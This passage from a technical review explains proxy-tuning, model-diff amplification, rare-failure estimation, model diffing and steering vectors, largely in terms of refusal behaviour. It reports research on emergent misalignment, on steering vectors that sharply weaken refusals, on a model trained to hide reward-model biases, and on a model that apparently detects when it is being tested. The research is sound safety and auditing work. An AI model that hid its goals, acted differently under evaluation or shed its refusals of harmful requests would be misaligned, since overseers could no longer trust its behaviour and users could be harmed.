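Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, reached the same formula by a different route, which they call emulated fine-tuning. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a reward function r(x, y) scores each answer y to a prompt x and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its base version. Training therefore looks for the model π that maximises

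average of r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_base)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution:

π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The tuned model takes the base model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

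r(x, y) = β log[π_tuned(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. The remaining term is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. It is positive for answers that fine-tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely, which is why Mitchell and colleagues treat it as an implicit reward.

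In the three-token example, fine-tuning raised the small model's probability of "Sorry" from 21 to 79 per cent, a log-ratio of 1.3 (with β = 1), and cut "Sure" from 58 to 11 per cent, a log-ratio of −1.7. The gap between these log-ratios is 3, the same as the gap between the logit offsets, because log-ratios and logit offsets differ only by a constant that is the same for every token. Adding such a constant does not change the softmax output, so both forms give the same probabilities.

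This reading works for any tuned model and its base, even if nobody used reinforcement learning, because one can always define a reward as the log-ratio. The derivation therefore can't show that the reward measures anything worthwhile. The real assumption comes when Mitchell and colleagues attach a small pair's reward to a large base model:

π(y | x) ∝ π_large base(y | x) × π_small tuned(y | x) / π_small base(y | x)

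Applying the fine-tuning shift exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which is not feasible. The method instead rescales after each token, which gives proxy-tuning with α = 1.

### What a larger base model adds

The same formula can be used for up-scaling, which adds a small pair's offset to a large base model, as proxy-tuning does, or for down-scaling, which adds a large pair's offset to a small base model. Down-scaling has no practical use because it requires the large tuned model anyway, but comparing the two helps separate what a model gains from larger pretraining from what it gains from larger fine-tuning.

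Mitchell and colleagues did this for the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones had up to 180 billion. They used 256 prompts from a dialogue dataset and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. On average, up-scaling achieved nearly 70 per cent of the improvement in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned model. It improved helpfulness less, while down-scaling improved helpfulness more than accuracy.

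Mitchell and colleagues measured their 70 per cent from the small tuned model, which is a stricter starting point than Liu and colleagues used, so it is not a worse result than Liu and colleagues' 88 per cent. The 70 per cent depends on GPT-4's fact-checking, however. On 100 test answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them. This suggests that the hired annotators made more mistakes than GPT-4, but the measurement is still quite noisy.

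They also tried to stop plain subtraction from giving huge boosts to very unlikely tokens. For any token outside the small tuned model's most likely candidates, they removed the boost from the larger base model. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with the mildest version but rose to about 0.35 with the two stronger ones, and helpfulness hardly changed. The simple sum seems to do about as well without this protection.

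### Mixing a helpful offset with a harmless one

An operator can add more than one offset at once. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B twice, once on examples of helpful answers and once on examples of harmless ones, and blended the two shifts:

s_base + λ(s_helpful − s_small base) + (1 − λ)(s_harmless − s_small base)

Here s_base comes from either the 7B or the 70B base model, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower λ gives more weight to harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a question such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars, where any useful answer is harmful. λ can change from one request to the next, while ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance during training.

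Changing λ moved the steered models smoothly between more helpful and less harmful behaviour. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one made the answers more helpful for a given share of harmful replies. Mitchell and colleagues present this result in a graph based on GPT-4's judgements and give no figures for it in the text.

This experiment is more directly relevant to caution than the toxicity test, because it measures the drawbacks of caution as well as the benefits. A model that over-refused should score lower on helpfulness. But a single helpfulness score can't distinguish an unnecessary refusal from a poor answer, and the prompts did not specifically include harmless requests that look dangerous.

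### When a small model's shift suits a larger one

Using a less capable model to guide or train a more capable one goes by the name weak-to-strong. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, set out conditions under which a small pair's reward would rank answers in the same order as the large model's own reward. They make two assumptions, with a as a positive number that must be the same in both:

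π_small tuned(y | x) ∝ π_large tuned(y | x)^a

π_small base(y | x) ∝ π_large base(y | x)^a

Raising probabilities to a power makes a distribution flatter or sharper without changing the order of the answers. If both assumptions hold, dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives:

small model's reward = a × large model's reward + constant

The two rewards then agree on which answer is better. Real models will not fit exactly, so Ding and colleagues add an error term. If the error is small compared with the differences between answers, the ranking mostly stays the same.

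Taken literally, the assumptions are too strong. They require the small and large base models to rank all possible answers in the same order, which would mean the large model ranks answers no better than the small one. Even the three-token example violates them, since the large base model scores "Here" above "Sorry" and the small one scores them equally. But the conclusion still holds if fine-tuning would shift the large model in roughly the same direction as it shifted the small one, however different the two base models are. That is more plausible for a habit such as opening with an apology than for a judgement about which chemistry questions are dangerous.

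The value of a also matters more for proxy-tuning than for ranking. If a is 0.5, the small pair still ranks answers correctly, but its offset is half as strong as the large model's own shift would be. An operator could compensate by setting α = 2, but would have to find that value by testing.

Ding and colleagues use the small pair to rank several continuations proposed by the large model. The pair's log-ratio scores each continuation, and a tree search expands the most promising ones until it has complete answers to choose from. With Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version as the small pair, Llama 3 8B improved from −0.68 to −0.10 on an instruction-following test scored by a separate reward model. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 0.90 to 1.33. However, the steered Llama 3 8B still scored well below the small instruction-tuned model, which scored 0.64 by itself.

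This is probably because the search can choose only among continuations that the large model generates, while a logit offset can make the large model produce tokens that it otherwise almost never would. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on arithmetic solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs, more than 99 per cent of the steered models' solutions used the same mark. An offset should therefore work better than the search on a base model that rarely refuses, but neither Ding and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on such a model.

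It is less clear whether the method gets worse as the gap in size grows. The best evidence that it does comes from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which trains the larger model instead of adding an offset to its token scores while it runs. The small tuned and untuned models together generate the training answers by contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that tuning made more likely.

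The contrast helps in this setting. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on ordinary answers from the tuned 3B model barely changed its average score on two instruction-following tests (from 35.2 to 35.9), while training it on contrastive answers raised the score to 48.0. A 7B model gained more from another 7B model than from a 1.5B one. But the 7B source is also a better model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the size gap between source and target.

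The Llama 2 results don't show the same decline. On AlpacaFarm, the offset closed 19 per cent of the gap between the small and large chat models at 13B and 70 per cent at 70B. It closed 36 and 31 per cent on arithmetic, and 26 and 27 per cent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. A tenfold difference in size therefore did no obvious harm on these three tests. None of them measures refusal, where the small model's decisions may matter more.

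### Models with different vocabularies

The source and target models used to need a shared vocabulary, so the source had to come from the target's own family or share its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction for most current open models by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text (one byte per letter in plain English text).

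Getting next-byte probabilities is difficult because a model predicts whole tokens, and the text so far may stop in the middle of one. If the text ends in "S", for instance, that letter could be the start of "Sure" or "Sorry". The method finds all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model then gives a probability for each possible next byte, and the proxy-tuning formula applies as before.

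The results differ slightly from those of the token version. In the three-token example, "Sure" and "Sorry" share a first letter, so the first choice is between "S" and "H", and the second is between "u" and "o". Applying the offset at both steps gives "Sorry" a probability of about 64 per cent rather than 58, because the probabilities are rescaled after each letter instead of after each word.

Hayase and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B using the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from a different developer. On school maths problems, the steered model scored 76.6 per cent, compared with 55.3 for the large base model and 51.9 for the small tuned one. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 59.5, compared with 27.8 for the large base model and 35.2 for the small tuned one. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how well a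 model follows open-ended instructions, the steered model and the small tuned model both scored 33.5.

This pattern fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that the larger model improved results that depend on knowledge and reasoning, while instruction-following stayed at the small model's level. If refusal behaves like instruction-following, a target steered this way would refuse only about as well as its source. Hayase and colleagues did not test refusal, but with their method an operator could choose a source with low over-refusal and low harmful compliance from any family of small models, as long as its base version is also available.

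### The cost of three models, and the tokens that matter

Running three models takes more time and memory than running one. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B. The slowdown shrinks as the target model grows because the two small models make up less of the total. Two 7B models bring the total for a 70B target to 84 billion parameters, a fifth more than the target alone, but they roughly double the total for a 13B target. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. In a trial with the three models on separate processors, proxy-tuning ran at a similar speed to one tuned model.

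Working in bytes also requires several times as many steps to generate a reply, because English text averages about 4.5 characters per OLMo 2 token.

Much of this work may be unnecessary, because the offset often leaves the most likely token unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the large base model's most likely token at 13.5 per cent of positions in arithmetic, 18.0 per cent on TruthfulQA and 24.6 per cent on ToxiGen, where the model has to decline. On AlpacaFarm's open-ended instructions, it changed the most likely token most often at the start of the reply.

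Refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply, but Liu and colleagues report that applying the offset only to those words has limited success, because the base model tends to fall back into endless repetition once the steering stops. This problem may be specific to base models. An instruction-tuned target could probably finish a reply without help, but they did not try early-token steering on one.

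Mitchell and colleagues sped up generation without switching the offset off. They found that the small tuned model and the full combination usually agree, and disagree strongly at only a few tokens, so they let the small tuned model write several tokens ahead and had the two base models check the whole block at once. Where the combined scores would have produced a different token, they resumed from that point. This technique, called speculative decoding, leaves the output unchanged. With blocks of eight tokens, it raised the speed of a 7B Llama 2 chat model up-scaled to 70B from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on the Reddit questions. The 70B chat model generated 9.3 with ordinary decoding.

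Proxy-tuning also needs the target model's token scores, but not its weights, so a company could in principle let customers steer a private model by publishing its logits. When Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply. These limits ruled out steering longer outputs such as written refusals, so they tested only multiple-choice questions about recent news. An offset from a 7B model with further training on relevant articles raised accuracy on these questions from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

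## Amplifying the output difference between a model and its fine-tuned version

Proxy-tuning takes the difference in logits between a small fine-tuned model and its untuned version, and adds it to a larger model's logits. A researcher can also add this offset to the small fine-tuned model itself. Because that model already contains the change once, it then behaves roughly as if it had been fine-tuned further in the same direction. This does not transfer the change to a larger model, but it helps show what the offset contains, including behaviours too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

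### Going past the fine-tuned model

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, introduced the method. With s for a model's logits before and after a stage of training, the formula is:

s_amplified = s_after + α(s_after − s_before)

At α = 0 this is the trained model, and at α = 1 the change from training counts twice.

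The first test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data about a narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad, and then gave it a message from a user who was fed up with their husband. The model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Across different mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

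Goodfire also tested refusal by asking OLMo 2 1B for a hurtful remark to parents planning a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before a final stage of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts after it. When that stage was only 5 per cent complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. Amplification therefore revealed that refusal was weakening long before ordinary sampling could. However, the test used a single mild request, and some of the replies counted as harmful contained an insult followed by a note declining to be hurtful.

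Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applied the same formula to a much larger model, using Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier training snapshot as the "before" models. In invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than Sonnet 4 to say it was being tested, even without amplification. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may detect a test even when it doesn't mention one.

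Anthropic found similar results in a separate comparison of an early snapshot with the final model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can label. Features for fake or fictional content were among those that increased most on these scenarios. On one set of prompts, the second-largest increase was in a feature labelled "AI refusal and cautious response language", though an automated system generated most of the labels.

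Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes offered "a reality check" when a user made a factual mistake. Anthropic links this to training against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and suggests that taking such training too far could make a model rude.

### A family of models along one line

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) goes in the other direction to measure how rare a failure is. The fine-tuned model N fails less often than the model M it started from, so the method moves from N through M and beyond it, until failures are common enough to count.

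For the text so far, h, and each possible next token, u, they take the difference in log-probabilities:

d(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) − log p_N(u | h)

This gives one number per token, so d is a vector as long as the vocabulary. Adding multiples of it to M produces a family of distributions:

log p_α(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) + α d(u | h) − log Z_α(h)

Z_α(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here α = 0 gives the starting model M, α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model N, and positive values extrapolate past M, away from N. In Goodfire's formula, α = 0 gives the trained model instead.

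Suppose a failing token has a probability of 0.001 in M and 0.0001 in N. The ratio is 10, so each increase of 1 in α multiplies the token's weight by 10. The weight is 0.01 at α = 1 and 0.1 at α = 2, while the combined weight of the other tokens stays close to 1. Dividing by the total weight gives probabilities of about 1 and 9 per cent.

| α | Probability of the failing token (%) |
|---|---|
| −1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.01 |
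| 0 (starting model) | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 4 | 91 |

The first few steps each multiply the probability by about ten. After that it flattens out, because it can't pass 100 per cent.

The same α can have a different effect with another fine-tune. If fine-tuning had only halved the failing token's probability, to 0.0005, reaching a failure rate of 1 per cent would take an α of about 3.3. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore also measure each amplified model's KL divergence from M, as emulated fine-tuning does. In this example, the divergence at a failure rate of 1 per cent is 0.014 with either fine-tune.

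That match is exact only when there are two possible outcomes, failure and success. Real completions vary in many other ways, but the match held fairly well in a test with six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, three trained towards a failure and three away from it. Their failure rates followed different curves against α but nearly the same curve against divergence, over about four orders of magnitude. All six shared a starting model, a prompt and a type of failure, so the test doesn't show that divergence is comparable across tasks.

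### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Divergence has a practical advantage too, since nobody has to check which completions failed in order to calculate it. The method uses it to decide where to measure:

1. Generate completions at a range of α values and measure the divergence from M at each.
2. Use the shape of that curve to choose a value α* at which failures should be common but not yet levelling off.
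3. Generate 1,024 new completions at α* and count the failures.
4. Calculate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate is rising at α*, and follow a straight line back to M and N.

The slope in step 4 comes from the failing completions themselves. For each one, Reichherzer and colleagues add up, token by token, how much larger d is for the chosen token than for the average alternative. The mean of these totals is the slope, and the estimate for any other point β on the line is:

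P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × slope]

In the example with the failing token, the slope at α = 1 is 2.28, and the formula estimates the fine-tuned model's failure rate at 0.0104 per cent, very close to the true 0.01 per cent. At α = 3, the slope has dropped to 1.15 and the estimate is 0.5 per cent, fifty times too high. A larger α produces more failures, which makes the count more precise, but the extrapolation becomes very inaccurate if the failure rate has begun to level off at that α.

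Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with short coding tasks. In one, the model had to compare two secret tokens and failed if it used an ordinary equality test, which can leak information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed, which was enough for an estimate. Measuring the two models' failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand completions.

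Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, at rates down to a few in 100,000. This is a strong result for the computation required, although it covers only cases where direct sampling had found at least five failures. With stricter rules for choosing α*, the method gave no estimate for five of 35 rates and came within a factor of three on the other 30. The tests used one model, fixed prompts and code, so it is unknown whether the method would work for a failure to refuse.

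*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) came closer to answering that question, using an earlier version of the method and a less safe variant of Qwen 3 4B. The method distinguished harmful requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. Direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many attempts to do this as reliably.

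The main alternative is importance sampling, which generates failures from a model where they are common and weights each one according to its probability in the model of interest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement. When Reichherzer and colleagues ran a version of it along their line of models, its typical error on short expressions was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many labelled completions.

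On longer functions, importance sampling sometimes failed badly. It underestimated one rate more than sixtyfold, while extrapolation overestimated it by 31 per cent. Importance sampling can only reweight programs that appear in the amplified sample, and that sample contained none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model wrote in that test.

Extrapolation doesn't fully avoid this problem. For a function that converts a file from one format to another, its estimate was 86 per cent of the measured rate, even though none of the five failing programs in the direct count appeared in the amplified batch. Those five loaded the file safely and failed only because they didn't catch one type of error. The estimate was based on different failures, so its accuracy may have been luck. One training step later, the estimate for the same function was only an eighth of the measured rate.

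A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives a simpler case. Suppose a model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, and the less safe variant uses only "numbskull". Mixing the two models makes "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, so the extrapolated rate of insults is about ten times too low.

### Reading the difference without generating text

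Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the original and fine-tuned models without generating text. They run both models over about 1,000 samples of ordinary web text and compare the logits at each of the first 30 tokens. They then rank tokens by how often they are among the 100 whose logits fine-tuning raised most at a given position. If fine-tuning taught a model about baking, "cake" may rank high even though none of the text is about food. This resembles Liu and colleagues' list of the words that proxy-tuning made more likely, except that the text here is unrelated to the training.

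Kocher and colleagues compared their method with the activation-difference method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The traces found in that paper mostly disappeared once the training data included ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues varied the mixture from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. At every ratio, a language-model judge rated more of the tokens from their method relevant to the training than those from the activation-difference method. An automated investigator built on GPT-5 also identified the subject of the training better with their tokens than with the activation-difference method or with no token list.

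When a model has learned several things, the ranked list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues separated them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

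The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that had 52 biases about what AI reward models prefer and had been trained further to conceal them. Tokens related to at least a third of the biases appeared near the top of the list. They included "chocolate", for a belief that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", for a belief about that programming language. Colour names appeared for Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a bias about Spanish replies.

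That is a good result for a single pass with no targeted questions. But Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to biases while looking at the full list of biases, and some of the matches, such as "math" and "population", are loose. An auditor who saw only the token "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate, but not what the bias was.

### Describing the difference in words

Other methods describe the differences in sentences instead of a list of tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two that need only the models' replies. Both start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The simple method has a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The feature-based method passes the replies through a third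 model with a sparse autoencoder, finds the features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's, and turns them into sentences.

A judge then checked each sentence against replies to 500 new prompts, recording how often the described behaviour appeared and how often the sentence attributed it to the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the simple method gave more general descriptions. For example, when a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, the simple method reported more tables, while the feature-based one reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

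Both methods detected the harmful advice from a Qwen 2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but only the simple method detected that its replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because that assumption never appeared in its replies.

Features may still be useful for comparing models despite these results. The feature-based method used only the finished replies, whereas Anthropic's comparison used activations from the model under study. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models differed most, and found mainly formatting differences. Diff Mining may have done better at identifying content because its test models were trained so narrowly. To detect a difference in refusal, methods that analyse replies would also need prompts that one of the models refuses.

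### What amplified output can mislead about

Amplification multiplies every difference between two models, including accidental ones, and too high an α makes the text incoherent. The safe range depends on how far apart the models are. Goodfire used α = 0.3 for the medical models and α = 20 for OLMo, whose logits had barely changed after 5 per cent of a training stage. The same setting would probably be too strong for a model later in that stage. Kocher and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can make a token much more likely but still so improbable that the text becomes incoherent before α is high enough to produce it. Their method can still detect such a token without generating it.

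Fluent output can also mislead, because it may show behaviour that the ordinary model almost never produces. The harmful reply that appeared once in 30 amplified attempts appeared only once in 10,000 without amplification, and Goodfire warns against using amplified rates to measure prevalence. Part of the 300-fold rise may also come from the sampling settings. In that experiment, Goodfire excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5 per cent of the probability at each step. A token just below that cutoff never appears in ordinary output, but slight amplification can raise it above the cutoff.

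The effect also builds up over a reply. Each amplified token becomes part of the context for both models, so after a sentence or two that context may be text that neither model would have produced on its own. The bluntness of Anthropic's amplified model therefore suggests the direction of training but doesn't show how Claude Sonnet 4.5 talks to users.

Proxy-tuning with a steering strength above 1 carries the same risk for a larger model, because it amplifies the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' outputs before adding it to the larger model's output. The larger model could then become more cautious but also show habits that the small tuned model rarely shows.

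## Turning the activation difference between two variants into a steering vector

Proxy-tuning and amplification both use the difference between two variants' final scores. The variants' activations also differ at every earlier layer, and a researcher can turn those differences into a steering vector. This takes less compute because the researcher does the subtraction once, in advance, and then runs only the target model. The drawback is that one fixed vector can only approximate a difference that changes with every token.

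### Paired subtraction

Cao and colleagues subtract an original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned copy, then average the differences within each prompt and across prompts. They use prompts without answers so both models read the same tokens. The result is one vector per layer, which they scale and add to the original model's activations at that layer.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A three-token prompt gives the differences (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and a one-token prompt gives (0, 4). The prompt averages are (2, 0) and (0, 4), so the steering vector is their average, (1, 2). Averaging all four tokens together would give (1.5, 1), because the longer prompt would get more weight. With α = 2, steering changes an activation of (5, 5) to (7, 9).

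Cao and colleagues use "base" for any original model before the narrow fine-tuning, including instruction-tuned ones. Their original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests. Their vectors therefore measure what a narrow fine-tune added to an already cautious model, and provide little evidence about what instruction tuning adds to a text predictor.

### Emergent misalignment

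In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. This spread of bad behaviour from one training subject to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector taken from such a fine-tune would have the same effect.

Their main training set had 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They built the vectors from the requests alone, added them to the original models, and tested the steered models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). A judge model scored each reply for harmfulness and coherence, and they counted only replies that were both harmful and coherent.

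Cao and colleagues did this for six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. On StrongREJECT, the share of harmful responses rose from at most 3 per cent in the original models to between 11 and 58 per cent in the steered ones. On HEx-PHI, it rose from at most 4 per cent to between 15 and 62 per cent. The share rose in all 16 categories of request in the two sets, although the vectors came from a fine-tune about code. Vectors from fine-tunes on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised it in Qwen3.5-27B, the only model they tried these vectors on.

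A control with secure code suggests that the bad examples, not steering itself, cause the harmful replies. The vector from a fine-tune on secure code produced no harmful replies, and nearly every reply was coherent. However, Cao and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may simply have been weaker.

"Misalignment" may also be the wrong name for what they measured. Both test sets consist of direct harmful requests, which a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse, as Cao and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work. The rates show that the steered models lost much of their ability to refuse, but not whether they became hostile or deceptive in ordinary conversation.

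Cao and colleagues also conclude that steering is more harmful than the fine-tuning it came from, since every steered model gave more harmful replies than its fine-tuned counterpart. This result is less secure, because they multiplied the average difference by more than 1 and added it at several layers, which goes past the fine-tuned model as amplification does. On StrongREJECT, 0.6 per cent of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's replies were harmful, compared with 2.2 per cent for the original and 20 per cent for the steered version. The measurements are also noisy. For the steered Qwen3.5-27B, they report 23 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another for what appear to be identical settings, while the fine-tuned model scored 20 per cent.

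The vectors also failed to reproduce some effects of fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful replies to 10 per cent of StrongREJECT requests and 15 per cent of HEx-PHI requests, but steering with its vector produced none. After fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen3.5-27B often put irrelevant programming into its harmful replies to StrongREJECT, scoring 40 out of 100 on a measure of this, while the steered model scored 11. One possible reason is that Cao and colleagues recorded activations only on the requests, not while the fine-tuned model was writing code.

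This study did not include a model fine-tuned towards caution. But if a vector from a model fine-tuned on code can affect how the target model responds to requests about fraud, a vector from a model trained to decline medical questions might also make the target decline questions about cooking. A researcher who extracts a caution vector from a narrow fine-tune should therefore measure over-refusal on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

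### What one constant vector can express

A fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's by a different amount for every token, and paired subtraction replaces all these differences with their average. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, provide a way to work out what that loses. They start from an ideal correction, which they call the oracle:

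δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

Adding δ(x) to the original model's activation gives exactly the tuned model's activation at that layer. This is the same paired difference that Cao and colleagues compute, before any averaging. If v is its average, then

δ(x) = v + [δ(x) − v]

A constant steering vector supplies the first part. The part in brackets depends on the text, and the constant vector leaves it out.

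For small weight changes, we can see why the second part exists. Take a simple MLP with output y = W₂φ(W₁h), where h is the incoming activation, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and φ is a fixed non-linear function applied to each number. If fine-tuning changes the matrices by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ ΔW₂φ(W₁h) + W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ (ΔW₁h)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both terms contain h, so the shift varies from token to token. A constant vector would reproduce it exactly only if fine-tuning had moved every output by the same amount.

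This limitation matters for refusal, because a good refusal policy treats some requests differently from others. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some direction exceeds 3, with these invented values:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 | 0 |
| Original + average difference (α = 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Original + average difference (α = 2) | 5 | 4 |

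Fine-tuning moved harmful requests by 4 and did not move harmless ones, so with equal numbers of each the average difference is 2. At α = 1 the steered model refuses neither request, and at α = 2 it refuses both. Between 1 and 1.5 it would refuse just the harmful one, but only because the original model already scored that request slightly higher. Fine-tuning widened that gap from 1 to 5, whereas adding a constant vector leaves it at 1 at any strength.

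A constant steering vector can work better in a real model than in this example. The layers after the steered one are non-linear, so adding the same vector can change the reply to one request and not another. If the original model already distinguishes dangerous requests clearly from others, adding a constant vector may be enough to make it refuse them.

Adila and colleagues measured how much this restriction reduces performance. They trained one constant vector per layer for each of four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on six tasks including reading comprehension, common-sense questions and arithmetic. On average, these vectors scored 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. Small adapters, which compute a different shift for each activation, came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. The simplest kind of adapter did better than the constant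 vector on three of the four models.

The drop in score with constant vectors varied widely by task. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about a passage, Gemma 3 1B scored 74.2 per cent with constant vectors, 83.1 with the simplest adapter and 83.3 with full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing on the same test, even though the right answer depends on the passage, probably because the larger model could already work out the answer and only needed steering to give it in the right form.

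These results are probably an upper limit on what paired subtraction can achieve, because Adila and colleagues trained their vectors to do well on each task instead of averaging activation differences. None of the six tasks involved refusal. The theory assumes small changes, as they acknowledge, so it offers little guidance at high steering strengths.

### Training a vector on a frozen model

A steering vector can also be trained directly, without a fine-tuned model. The researcher freezes the original model's weights, adds a vector initialised to zero at one or more layers, and trains only those vectors until the model behaves as wanted. Like an activation difference, a trained vector shifts the activations by a constant amount, but it is optimised for its effect on the output.

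Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors this way to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning. For each problem, the frozen model wrote 16 answers and an automatic checker scored them. The training signal for an answer y to a problem x was its advantage:

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − average reward of all the answers to x

If a right answer earns 1 and 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training changes the vectors so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely.

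With a vector at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9 per cent on six maths tests, against 43.8 for full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 25.8, against 26.4. Their starting scores were 14.3 and 11.7 per cent with tokens sampled according to their probabilities, but the untrained models scored 24.8 and 21.5 when they always took the most likely token. Much of the gain, especially for Llama, may therefore come from making the model less erratic, not from better reasoning.

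A vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret, because only the final matrix W comes after it. If we ignore a rescaling step, the logits become

W(h + s) = Wh + Ws

so the vector s adds the same logit offset, Ws, at every position. In proxy-tuning, by contrast, the offset changes with the text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues simply put "To" at the end of the prompt and used no vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector had achieved.

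A vector trained for caution could take a similar shortcut by raising the score of "Sorry" at the start of every reply. The model would then refuse more often without getting any better at choosing what to refuse. Training on both harmful and harmless requests should discourage this, since a vector that makes the model refuse everything would do badly on the harmless ones.

Vectors at different layers also reached similar accuracy in different ways. Sinii and colleagues followed the shift caused by an early-layer vector through the model and found that it was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at later layers. Low similarity between two steering vectors from different layers is therefore weak evidence that they affect behaviour differently.

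### Moving trained vectors between variants

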